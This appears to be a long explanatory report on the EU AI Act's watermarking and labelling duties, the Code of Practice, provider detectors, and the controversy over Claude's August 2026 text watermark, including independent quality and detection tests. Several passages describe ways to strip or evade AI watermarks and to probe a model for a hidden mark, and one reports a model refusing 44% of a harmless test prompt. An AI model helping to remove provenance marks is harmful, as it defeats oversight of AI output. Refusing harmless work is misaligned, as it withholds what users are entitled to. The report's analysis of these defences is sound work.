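The Commission excludes short outputs from the duty, such as single words, image captions and button labels. It also excludes source code, any comments integral to it, and messages that only machines will process. A configuration file is unlikely to deceive anyone, and code is hard to watermark safely. Playlists and smart-meter readings are also excluded, because the AI only selects or records something that already exists.

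Some business uses are also exempt. A company doesn't have to mark strictly technical output, such as an engineering design, if only a limited group of staff will see it and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. In film, game and advertising production, a provider can mark only the final output. For a car's navigation system, metadata alone is enough if technical measures stop the output from leaving the car.

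The hardest cases involve people's own material. Providers don't have to mark "standard editing" or changes that leave the substance of the input alone. The Commission gives dozens of examples, including these:

| Material | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Spellchecking, minor polishing, translation | Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Pictures | Removing red-eye or dust spots, blurring faces, turning black and white into colour | Replacing a face, changing someone's skin colour, adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning |
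| Sound | Noise reduction, transcription, a customised voice for a disabled person's own words | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

The exemption for translation would help people who need AI only for the language, such as the researcher in Seoul. But it doesn't require companies to leave translations unmarked, and Claude's watermark covers them. Companies have a good reason to mark translations, because otherwise a student could have a chatbot write an essay in French, then ask for it in English and receive an unmarked copy.

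The same image-editing tool can do standard editing when it removes a cluttered background from a photograph of a chair, but may change a photograph's meaning when it removes a minister from a meeting. Software can't easily distinguish between these cases, so a cautious provider will mark both. This makes the mark less informative, because it also appears on harmless edits. The Code encourages companies to reduce this problem by recording the type of change, such as "object removal", in the metadata.

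### Open-source generators

Much of the AI Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, but Article 50 does. A developer who publishes a complete image-making app as open source therefore has the same duty as Google to mark its output. The duty doesn't apply to a developer who publishes only the model's weights, because the Commission treats a model on its own as a component, not an AI system.

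If a start-up in Berlin downloads those weights and builds a portrait website, it becomes the provider and must mark the portraits and supply a detector. It can rely on a watermark the model's developer built into the weights, but it remains responsible if the watermark doesn't work. If a hobbyist runs the same weights at home, probably nobody has to mark the pictures, because the developer supplied only a component and the hobbyist's use is purely personal.

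The Commission encourages developers of models to add marks even though Article 50(2) doesn't require them to, since this makes compliance easier for everyone who builds on the model. Developers can also sign the Code for a model alone. Signatories' terms of use must normally forbid the deliberate removal of metadata marks. Signatories that use open-source licences only have to advise users against it in the documentation, because a ban could conflict with the freedom to modify that these licences grant.

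### Two layers of marks

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission. The first draft, in December 2025, called for fingerprinting or logging as a further layer where metadata and watermarks fell short. The second draft, in March 2026, required two layers and made fingerprinting and logging optional. The final version, in June, kept that design.

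Signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and a watermark for pictures, sound, video and text in files. The metadata must record whether AI generated or altered the content. The final Code encourages companies to add the name of the system, their own name and the time of generation, but doesn't require it. The fuller history therefore remains optional, as it was in the draft that WITNESS criticised. The Code also recommends storing any personal information separately from the AI record, which partly makes the distinction between system and personal provenance that WITNESS wanted.

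Free-form text can't hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The requirement applies to texts of about 200 tokens or more. According to Uuk, Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers and that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

The Code counts an HTML file as containerised text but the words displayed on a web page as free-form text, so the same article may need two marks when a chatbot exports it as a file and only one when it appears in the chat. If someone copies the words out of the file, the copy will not include the metadata.

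Fingerprinting and logging can supplement the marks but can't replace them. A company that logs output must let users see its logging policy and control what it keeps and for how long. The Code also states that it creates no general commitment to store prompts. These provisions limit the loss of privacy, but they also mean the Reddit hoax might still have been untraceable if its author had opted out of logging and then paraphrased the text.

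Signatories also promise to protect marks that other companies have added. If someone uploads a ChatGPT picture to another signatory's editor, the editor should keep the Content Credentials as far as it can. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for stripping machine-readable marks. These promises don't bind the independent developers who released many Sora watermark removers online. The drafters also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee what happens to content later.

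### Free detectors, with an exception for text

Signatories must make a detector available free of charge, as a public specification, a program or an online service. The detector must cover every kind of mark the company uses and identify which one it found. The general public must be able to check any content it may see. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of checks, if running the detector is expensive.

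Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations must always have free access with no limit on volume. Google has signed the Code, but its public checking website has daily limits and bans bulk checks, so the company needs to offer these groups another way to check content. Researchers could then measure SynthID's false-positive rate for themselves.

Users can also ask for a digitally signed copy of a result that includes the time of the check and a hash of the content. A newspaper could use this copy to prove what a detector reported in March, even if Google updates the detector in April and the result changes.

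If a company replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise old marks. If it shuts down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. These rules are needed because videos from a service such as Sora will stay in circulation long after OpenAI has closed it.

For free-form text, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts, because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. OpenAI's limits on access to the textGrain detector are therefore broadly in line with the Code. The experts include educational organisations, so the teacher in Lyon may still get access through the school, which would have to show a legitimate need and pass the company's checks. The drafters intend the restriction to be temporary but have set no end date.

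Keeping the detector from the public reduces careless accusations, but it also prevents most readers from checking text for the mark and makes it harder for someone accused of using AI to check the evidence. A school that relies on a restricted detector could at least give an accused student the signed result and the detector's error rates.

### Finding the right detector

Someone with a screenshot of a suspicious picture may not know which company's detector to try. Trying every detector takes time, sends the picture to many companies and increases the risk of a false alarm. If 50 detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one will flag an unmarked picture is about 5%.

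Under the Code, signatories must have a solution by 2 February 2027. One option is a signpost, a second mark that anyone's software can read and that identifies the detector to use. It could be an invisible pattern in the picture that contains little more than a code for "OpenAI". A fact-checker's program would read the signpost, send the picture to OpenAI's detector and get the full answer.

Because anyone can read a signpost, an attacker can test privately whether an edit has removed it. Losing it wouldn't erase the main watermark, but the fact-checker would again have to try every detector. The signpost also takes up some room in the picture, and the Code requires that it not weaken the main watermark.

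Companies can instead adopt a common access method that lets one program send a picture to the relevant detectors and interpret their results. They can also run a shared detector through a group that any signatory may join, or find another solution that works equally well. Google's website already covers several companies, but only because they all use SynthID, so it can't detect Meta's Content Seal.

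In the long run, the Commission wants standardised detectors that work for every provider and can run on a person's own device. That would protect privacy, because nobody would have to upload a picture to the company that made the generator. But it conflicts with Google's policy of keeping SynthID's detector secret to hinder attackers. Signed metadata doesn't require this secrecy, because reading a signature doesn't help anyone forge one. Meeting the Commission's aim for watermarks may require either finding a method that stays secure when everyone has the detector or accepting that determined people will remove the marks more easily.

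### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave generators already on the EU market by that date until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection rules. According to Ball, this group included most of the chatbots and image generators that people used in summer 2026. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the extra time has now run out. Providers don't have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August.

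A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

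The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. National market surveillance authorities handle most others, including the Berlin start-up's portrait website. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page.

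Anyone can complain about an AI system. The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the systems it supervises, and PPC Land reports that a complaint must give a detailed description and the country where the incident occurred. Complaints about other systems go to the national authorities.

Some of those authorities were slow to get ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that enforcement depends partly on governments appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

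No fine under Article 50(2) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The grace period for most large generators had only just ended, so the absence of fines doesn't yet suggest weak enforcement. The first useful test will be how regulators treat companies that still have no detector in 2027.

### Who signed the Code

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, including 103 that signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). The signatories of that section include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Anthropic has also signed, and it began marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026). The others include many small firms, the Barcelona Provincial Council and the airline Lufthansa.

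Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the November list. Their absence doesn't exempt them from Article 50(2) or show that they leave their output unmarked. Adobe helped found the Content Credentials standard, and ElevenLabs has adopted SynthID.

Companies that don't sign the Code give up an easier way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories do what they promised. Non-signatories have to show that their own methods are good enough, and different national authorities will assess those methods individually. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code point by point, and expects them to receive more requests for information.

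Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law, but authorities setting a fine may give it credit for measures it has taken under the Code. A company with an unusual product may still prefer not to sign. A firm that makes only short sound effects, for example, might want to argue that one mark is enough instead of building two.

### Objections to the rules

Critics can point out that no existing technique meets all four requirements. The Code's drafters say much the same about most content, so they require two layers. The layers have different weaknesses. If metadata survived on 30% of the copies of a picture and the watermark on 90%, and the losses were unrelated, 93% of the copies would keep at least one mark. Adding metadata to the watermark would raise the share of marked copies by only three percentage points, but the copies that kept their metadata would carry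 a much fuller record.

That reply works for pictures but not for text in a chat, which has only one layer of marking. When edits defeat OpenAI's text detector, there is no metadata to check instead. OpenAI can still comply with the law if nothing better is technically feasible, so a text watermark that meets the legal standard may not survive a determined rewrite.

Another weakness is the lack of a common test. The Code requires "a high level of reliability" but sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks using their own benchmarks. These tests must include realistic changes to the output, such as compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, but each company can choose how severe the changes are.

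Published results are therefore hard to compare. Mistral reported a higher detection rate for its text watermark than OpenAI did for short psychology passages, and at a stricter false-positive rate. Mistral's watermark may be better, or its test texts may have been longer or easier to mark. A regulator can't tell which from the percentages alone.

In the drafters' defence, a fixed threshold would have been difficult to set in 2026, because any threshold that short texts could meet would have been far too lenient for photographs. Authorities can ask for a company's test records and for access to its marks and detectors. The AI Office can also endorse common benchmarks later, and it will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission.

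The Code only encourages signatories to help create common benchmarks for detectors. It could have required a common test without setting a pass mark. Every company would run its detector on the same pictures and texts, with the same edits and the same false-positive rate, and publish the results. Customers and regulators could then compare them, and the results would help determine what counts as the state of the art. Without a common test, a regulator who suspects that a watermark is too weak may have to build one before bringing a case.

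Open models are the largest gap, because a forger can remove their watermarks. Some developers of open models, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, have signed the Code, but signing doesn't give them control over copies of their weights on other people's computers.

The rules can still apply to the services many people use to run open models, because most people would rather visit a website than install a model themselves, and whoever runs the website is a provider. If the Berlin start-up left its portraits unmarked, a German authority could order it to fix this or withdraw the service. The authority would have much less power over an anonymous website on another continent, and none of these measures would affect a forger working alone on a laptop.

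## Claude's text watermark of August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years without attracting much attention, but within days of Anthropic's announcement thousands of people were arguing about the plan online, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues believe this was the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. They argue that outsiders could check almost none of the claims either side made about Claude.

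### From announcement to detector

The first notice was a support page that news sites picked up on 11 August. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Claude models launched from 2 August would watermark their text and that older models would follow. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not yet published a detector. Anthropic hadn't explained the method either. The technology blogger John Gruber guessed in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that the watermark might consist of invisible characters. He asked what would happen if someone ran text recognition on a picture of Claude's text instead of copying it.

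Anthropic published an explanation of the watermark on 14 August. Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which changes only how the software randomly chooses between suitable words. Because the mark is in the words, it would survive text recognition or someone retyping the page.

The watermark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's products and in the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their cloud services. Users can't turn it off. Anthropic said it included everyone because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". This annoyed people outside Europe, including one user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, who asked why "a non EU citizen" should have to accept watermarks in text from a paid subscription.

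Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, pointed out that the software adds the watermark while the model is writing, so Anthropic could in principle apply it only for EU users. A reader replied that the AI Act also covers output used in the EU, such as a brochure that a customer in Chicago has Claude write for a client in Vienna. Even so, when OpenAI announced its own watermark in October, it planned to mark ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU, so a regional limit is technically possible. Regulators have not yet decided whether such a limit is enough in cases like the brochure.

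By 3 December, the day after the grace period for older systems ended, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 Claude models in its table. Six of the older models may not reliably produce the watermark if a developer changes the settings for how randomly they pick words. For instance, a model set to a temperature of zero always picks the most probable word, which leaves no random choice for the key to influence.

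Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with the free tool on Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* page, but the tool doesn't check text. In August Anthropic promised a text detector "soon". In early December it was in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Selected businesses could also use it to check their own Claude output. The public still had no access, as Stellman (2026) complained in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Aaronson, who had welcomed Anthropic's plan in August, had understood that anyone would be able to check.

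### What a detected mark shows

According to Anthropic, the detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It doesn't identify who owns the text or who is legally responsible for it. Someone may have since changed the text or combined it with other writing. If a journalist quotes 300 words from a press release that Claude wrote, the detector may find a watermark in the quotation even though the journalist wrote the rest of the article unaided.

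A mark also doesn't show how much Claude contributed to the ideas, as Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out. A student who submitted whatever Claude wrote could get the same result as one who only had it rephrase a finished draft.

### How many customers left

Business Insider found dozens of X posts by users who said they had cancelled because of the watermark, and it interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One had been on a plan that starts at $100 a month. Gizmodo reports that some users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to find out AI had done their work. Anthropic said the number of cancellations had not risen since the announcement.

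A few dozen posts are weak evidence about the rest of Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic had a reason to play down any losses. Still, nothing suggests a loss on the scale OpenAI feared after its 2023 survey of ChatGPT users.

### Whether the watermark makes prose worse

Gruber attacked the watermark again in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). In a follow-up, quoted by a reader on Aaronson's blog, he called it "highly unlikely" that a detectable signal could leave the meaning of a text unaffected. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* makes the related complaint that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. Information Age reports that users also worried about legal contracts and medical records, where a small change of wording can matter a great deal.

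Anthropic compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take each roll from the digits of pi instead of throwing a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from. Aaronson likewise argues that the watermark has no original document to damage, because the software picks words at random from the model's probabilities even without a watermark.

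If Claude is drafting a contract and gives "shall" a probability of 98% and "may" 2%, the watermark leaves those odds unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The customer therefore runs the same small risk of a wrong word with or without it. Lawyers have good reason to worry about that risk, but it comes from using a language model at all. The same reasoning answers much of 404 Media's complaint.

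Critics would be right to worry if Anthropic used the green-list method, which changes the model's probabilities. One of Aaronson's readers traced Gruber's view to a website that demonstrates this method. Anthropic's description of its watermark rules the method out, but the company has not published its exact settings. It reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures.

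### A test of the published method

Outsiders can't compare Claude's writing with and without the watermark, because Anthropic offers only the marked version. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested Google's public SynthID-Text code on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used the two-candidate version, which on average leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

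Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Two of the answers, one with the watermark and one without, started from the same random seed, the number that determines the software's sequence of random choices. The third had no watermark and a different seed, to measure how much two unwatermarked answers to the same question normally differ. Each model also wrote ten programs for each of 364 programming problems under each condition.

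One test of quality was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model. In another, an AI judge compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which were marked. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change with watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
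| Perplexity change with new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's win rate for marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Programs that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality in these two models. The results fell well within the limits that the researchers had set in advance for treating marked and unmarked answers as equivalent. On Llama, changing the seed affected perplexity more than the watermark did, and the judge rated most pairs as ties.

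The detection rates, measured at a false-positive rate of 1%, are low. Even at 400 tokens, or about 300 words, the detector missed more than 40% of the marked answers. OpenAI reported a much higher detection rate for its own watermark at that length, but with a different method, model and set of texts.

These figures describe the published method, not Claude. Both models are much smaller than Claude's leading ones, the prompts were in English, and the judge was a language model. The tests also used a simple detector that averages the scores, while Google's code includes one that can learn from examples, so Anthropic's detector may perform better. But larger models often have fewer likely words to choose from, which makes a watermark harder to detect, so the rates for Claude could be higher or lower.

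### Whether the watermark damages code

The most common objection was that a watermark would break code, since one wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Anthropic replied that the watermark doesn't affect text where only one answer is right, such as after "2 + 2 =". It can affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a code comment, but Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the code itself.

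The programming test mostly supports Anthropic, but not entirely. Gemma's watermarked programs worked 0.4 percentage points more often than its unmarked ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Llama's worked 3.1 points less often, which is unlikely to be chance. A loss of that size would mean 31 more failures per 1,000 programs, which would matter to people who pay for Claude to write software. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's watermark causes a similar loss.

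The detector did little better than guessing on code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would rank the marked one higher only 55–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs had exactly the same text with and without the watermark. Most were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

Aaronson expects most code to allow enough variation for a watermark, because a programmer can choose variable names, change the spacing or write a + b as b + a. He may be right about long programs, which this test hardly covered.

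Nemecek and colleagues treat the weak detection as a legal problem because they assume the AI Act's duty to make output detectable covers code, but the European Commission's Guidelines exclude source code from that duty. Anthropic could therefore leave code unmarked with little legal risk, which would answer the objection its programming customers care about most. Its software would then have to recognise reliably where the code in an answer begins and ends.

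### Whether the watermark could track users

Some users suspected that the watermark secretly identifies them. Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. The published SynthID-Text method does not embed a message that could identify a user. Researchers have designed other text watermarks that do carry a message, which could include an account number.

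But a company could identify its customers without putting any message in the text, by giving each customer a separate watermark key. Each customer's text would contain an ordinary watermark, and a customer who studied their own output would see nothing unusual. If a newspaper printed a leaked memo, the company could test the memo against every key, and the matching key would identify the account that produced it.

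Testing many keys makes accidental matches more likely, but a longer text can offset this. With a single key, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a score of about 2.3 times the typical chance variation. With a million keys, a 1% chance of any false match requires a score of about 5.6 times that variation. Because the expected score grows with the square root of the text's length, the company would need about six times as much text. If 400 tokens gave it an even chance of detecting a single key, about 2,300 tokens (some 1,700 words) would give it an even chance of identifying one customer among a million.

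A reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that if a company changed its keys regularly, the matching key would show roughly when the model wrote the text. The reader also wondered whether a company could use keys to catch accounts that resell access to its models. Aaronson agreed that a watermark could at least identify the model, and he found the timestamp idea interesting.

There is no evidence that Anthropic uses separate keys. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that neither the company nor its critics can prove their case, because no outside experiment can show how Anthropic assigns its keys. An independent inspector would have to examine the system that stores the keys.

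### Looking for the watermark without the key

Outsiders can sometimes find indirect evidence of a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examines whether someone without the key could confirm that Claude has one. SynthID-Text should favour the same choices for a word whenever the key and the few tokens before it are the same.

Desyatirikov first tried a published test based on this idea. It asks a model to copy the start of a sentence, which ends in a string of digits, and then add one of four words. Ten versions of the test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as marked, although the test did detect one in a model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. This is possibly because SynthID-Text skips the watermark when the same tokens have already appeared. If Anthropic's software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, text copied from the prompt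 would have no watermark at the point where the test looks for it.

A redesigned test gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces, then pick a fruit. The test used nine numbers, which differed only in the last digit, and ten ways of starting the sentence. A watermark should make the model pick certain fruits more often after certain final digits, however the sentence starts. In September, the average share of Fable's answers that named its most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points between final digits. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as marked, it varied by 7 and 12 points respectively.

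That looked like a watermark, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others. The refusals could have distorted the pattern, so under rules fixed in advance Desyatirikov had to call the result inconclusive. The same test also produced a 59-point variation on Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with no watermark.

Better evidence came in November, when Desyatirikov repeated the test after Anthropic had added Sonnet 5 to its list. The variation on Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern that closely matched Fable's, and the model refused nothing. An ordinary preference for certain digits would not appear in an otherwise unchanged model. Haiku 4.5 still showed no effect. Desyatirikov counted it as marked by then, but Anthropic's table from around 10 November had only one tick out of three for it, so its text may not yet have had a watermark.

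If two customers used this method to send Claude the same prompts and got clearly different patterns, they would have reason to suspect that their keys differed. Matching patterns would be less informative, because Anthropic could still have given other customers separate keys.

### Whether people can remove it

A GitHub tool that supposedly removes the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, the site's form of bookmark, within a week of the announcement. According to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody had published evidence that it worked. Most of its users can't test it themselves because they have no access to the detector. Tools that only delete hidden characters won't help, since Claude's watermark has none. People who inspected the text character by character found nothing that contradicted Anthropic's account.

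Having another model translate or rewrite the text probably removes the watermark, as with OpenAI's early watermark. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes it but adds that it is then "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

Watermarks similar to Claude's tend to survive light editing but not thorough paraphrasing. Some users complained that Claude's was too easy to remove, and others that they would never get rid of it, but neither complaint is quite right. Raschka notes that removing the watermark may make the text worse, because nobody outside the company knows which words carry the signal, so a remover has to change many of them.

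Aaronson says the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects text watermarks to do more good than harm, even though people can remove them. Researchers are also developing watermarks that are embedded in a text's meaning instead of its exact words, which should make them harder to remove by paraphrasing. Aaronson thinks these meaning-based watermarks work in practice.

### Human writing that Claude has edited

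In Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026), a blogger who uses Claude heavily for programming did not object to watermarks in code. But he called Anthropic's approach "aggressively writer-hostile" because his own prose could end up watermarked if he asked Claude to criticise a draft and pasted part of its reply into the text.

Anthropic replies that only words Claude chooses can carry the watermark, so light proofreading leaves very little of it. The arithmetic supports this. If Claude chose a fifth of the words in an essay, the average signal would be a fifth as strong, and a detector would need 25 times as much text for equally strong evidence. If 400 tokens were enough for text written entirely by Claude, the detector would need 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, of the proofread essay. Heavier editing would be easier to detect. If Claude chose half the words, the detector would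 need only four times as much text.

Nobody outside the company has measured how often Claude's detector flags human writing that Claude has edited, and research on such mixed texts is sparse. A published false-positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, so it doesn't cover this case.

### Checking 10,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of about 300 words with a detector that finds 59% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. These are the rates for Gemma, so the example shows how the published method might perform, not how Anthropic's detector does. The table gives the results if 1,000 or 100 of the essays are marked.

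| Marked essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 590 | 90 | 87% |
| 100 | 59 | 99 | 37% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because most of the essays are unmarked in both cases. When only 100 essays are marked, most of the flagged students handed in text with no watermark. The detector also misses 41 of the marked essays.

The university could reduce false accusations by checking a second essay from each of the 158 flagged students. If the 59 who used the model for the first essay also used it for the second, and the detector's errors on the two essays were unrelated, the detector would flag about 35 of them again, along with about one of the 99 who had not used it. About 97% of the students flagged twice would have submitted marked text. But the university would miss 65 of the 100 users, and it would still have to ask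 the students flagged twice what they had used the model for.

### Proposals for independent checks

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies, two of which Anthropic could carry out by itself. It could publish pairs of Claude's answers with and without the watermark, together with a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no. It could also disclose the watermark's settings, including whether it turns the watermark off where Claude has little choice of words. The researchers argue that disclosing the settings would reveal nothing about the key and not make the watermark easier to remove.

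The other proposals need cooperation beyond one company. Accredited auditors would inspect how companies manage their keys, and people could dispute a detector's result without relying on the company that produced it. Testers would use a shared protocol for watermarks and report results separately for each language and type of content. A common interface would let someone submit a text and get a score from each company's detector. The EU's Code already covers part of this last proposal, as signatories have until February 2027 to make it possible to find the right detector.

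Delbianco and colleagues have proposed an audit system that could form part of such a protocol. Before launch, a company would document the text lengths, languages and kinds of editing for which its error rates hold. Its detector would then report that the evidence supports a watermark, doesn't support one or is inconclusive. The system would set separate limits on how often the detector wrongly attributes a text to the model and how often it wrongly clears a marked one. In their simulation, texts of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing, although the Code calls for companies to watermark texts of that length.

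By December, independent researchers could apply to use Anthropic's detector, a step towards the access that Nemecek and colleagues wanted. Desyatirikov had applied but had not received access by the time of the November tests. Anthropic's support page still gave no error rates and did not explain how the company assigns keys. Publishing paired answers would take little effort and could largely settle the argument about quality, but only an inspection of the keys can address the suspicion of tracking.

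## The EU AI Act's duty on those who publish deepfakes and AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations and professionals that use a generator, to disclose when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake and when AI wrote or altered certain texts about public affairs. The duty doesn't fall on the companies that build generators. It exists because people who never use a detector learn nothing from a hidden mark. People must be able to see or hear the notice without a tool, so a magazine that publishes a deepfake made with Gemini can't rely on the SynthID watermark in the file.

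### Who has to label

A deployer has authority over the use of an AI system, which the European Commission takes to mean responsibility for deciding whether and how to use it. If an illustrator generates a picture on a magazine's instructions, the magazine, not the illustrator, is the deployer. A publisher outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet that condition.

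Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, summed up the idea as a right to know that a machine made something that could pass for real. The law gives people less than that because it exempts purely personal use, which in one of the Commission's examples includes individuals spreading deepfakes on social media. If the man in Spain made his Maduro picture in a purely personal capacity, he would not have had to label it even if the rules had applied in January. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally and must label them.

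Platforms aren't deployers of what their users post, because they have no say in how those users generate it. X would therefore have had no duty under Article 50(4) to label the Maduro picture either. A platform becomes a deployer when it uses AI for its own purposes, such as making a deepfake for its advertising.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deceptive media as one way to do so. That law covers fakes made with any tool, not only AI. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that, under the Commission's May draft of the Guidelines, an unlabelled deepfake could count as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. But if a private person makes a deepfake and a platform spreads it, the AI Act requires no one to tell viewers.

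### The four tests for a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The Commission divides this definition into four tests, and content must meet all of them to count as a deepfake.

The content must closely resemble its subject but need not be identical to it. The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission takes to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented woman waiting at an invented bus stop would therefore count, but a dragon would not, nor would an elephant driving a car. The third test requires a subject of a listed kind, but it excludes almost nothing that looks realistic because "entities" covers animals and other living things.

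Most hard cases therefore depend on the fourth test, whether someone would wrongly take the content to be authentic or truthful. The deployer's intentions don't matter. The deployer has to consider the whole reasonably foreseeable audience, including children or elderly people who may be easier to fool, but not everyone who might see a leaked copy of a company newsletter, for example. Context matters too. Cinema audiences expect artificial backgrounds, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors doesn't make a film a deepfake, but a digital replica of a dead actor does.

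One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating the staff on the year's results. Employees would assume that the executive had recorded the message, which would be false even if the executive had approved every word. An AI-generated picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody would take the scene for a photograph, even though the tower is real and may look perfect.

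Small changes to real material usually don't create a deepfake. An advertiser can correct the colours in a photograph of a car or put the car in front of an AI-generated mountain road, provided the result doesn't mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the car look better than it really does, the advertiser may have to label the picture. The Commission is stricter about news photographs, where substantial changes to the background can mislead people about the event.

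### AI-written text and the editorial exemption

The text rule covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. A report on a company's internal network doesn't count, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

Matters of public interest include politics, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may want to debate. The rule therefore applies beyond newspapers, for example to a weather service's storm warnings and a listed company's reports to investors. It doesn't cover fantasy novels or ordinary product descriptions, but it may cover product descriptions that make health or sustainability claims.

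A deployer can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Review means that someone with relevant knowledge and judgement examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on such grounds. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is having another AI system check the text. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved an article, the exemption no longer applies.

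Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says the public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of whoever holds it, but these can be for a company or a job title instead of a named editor.

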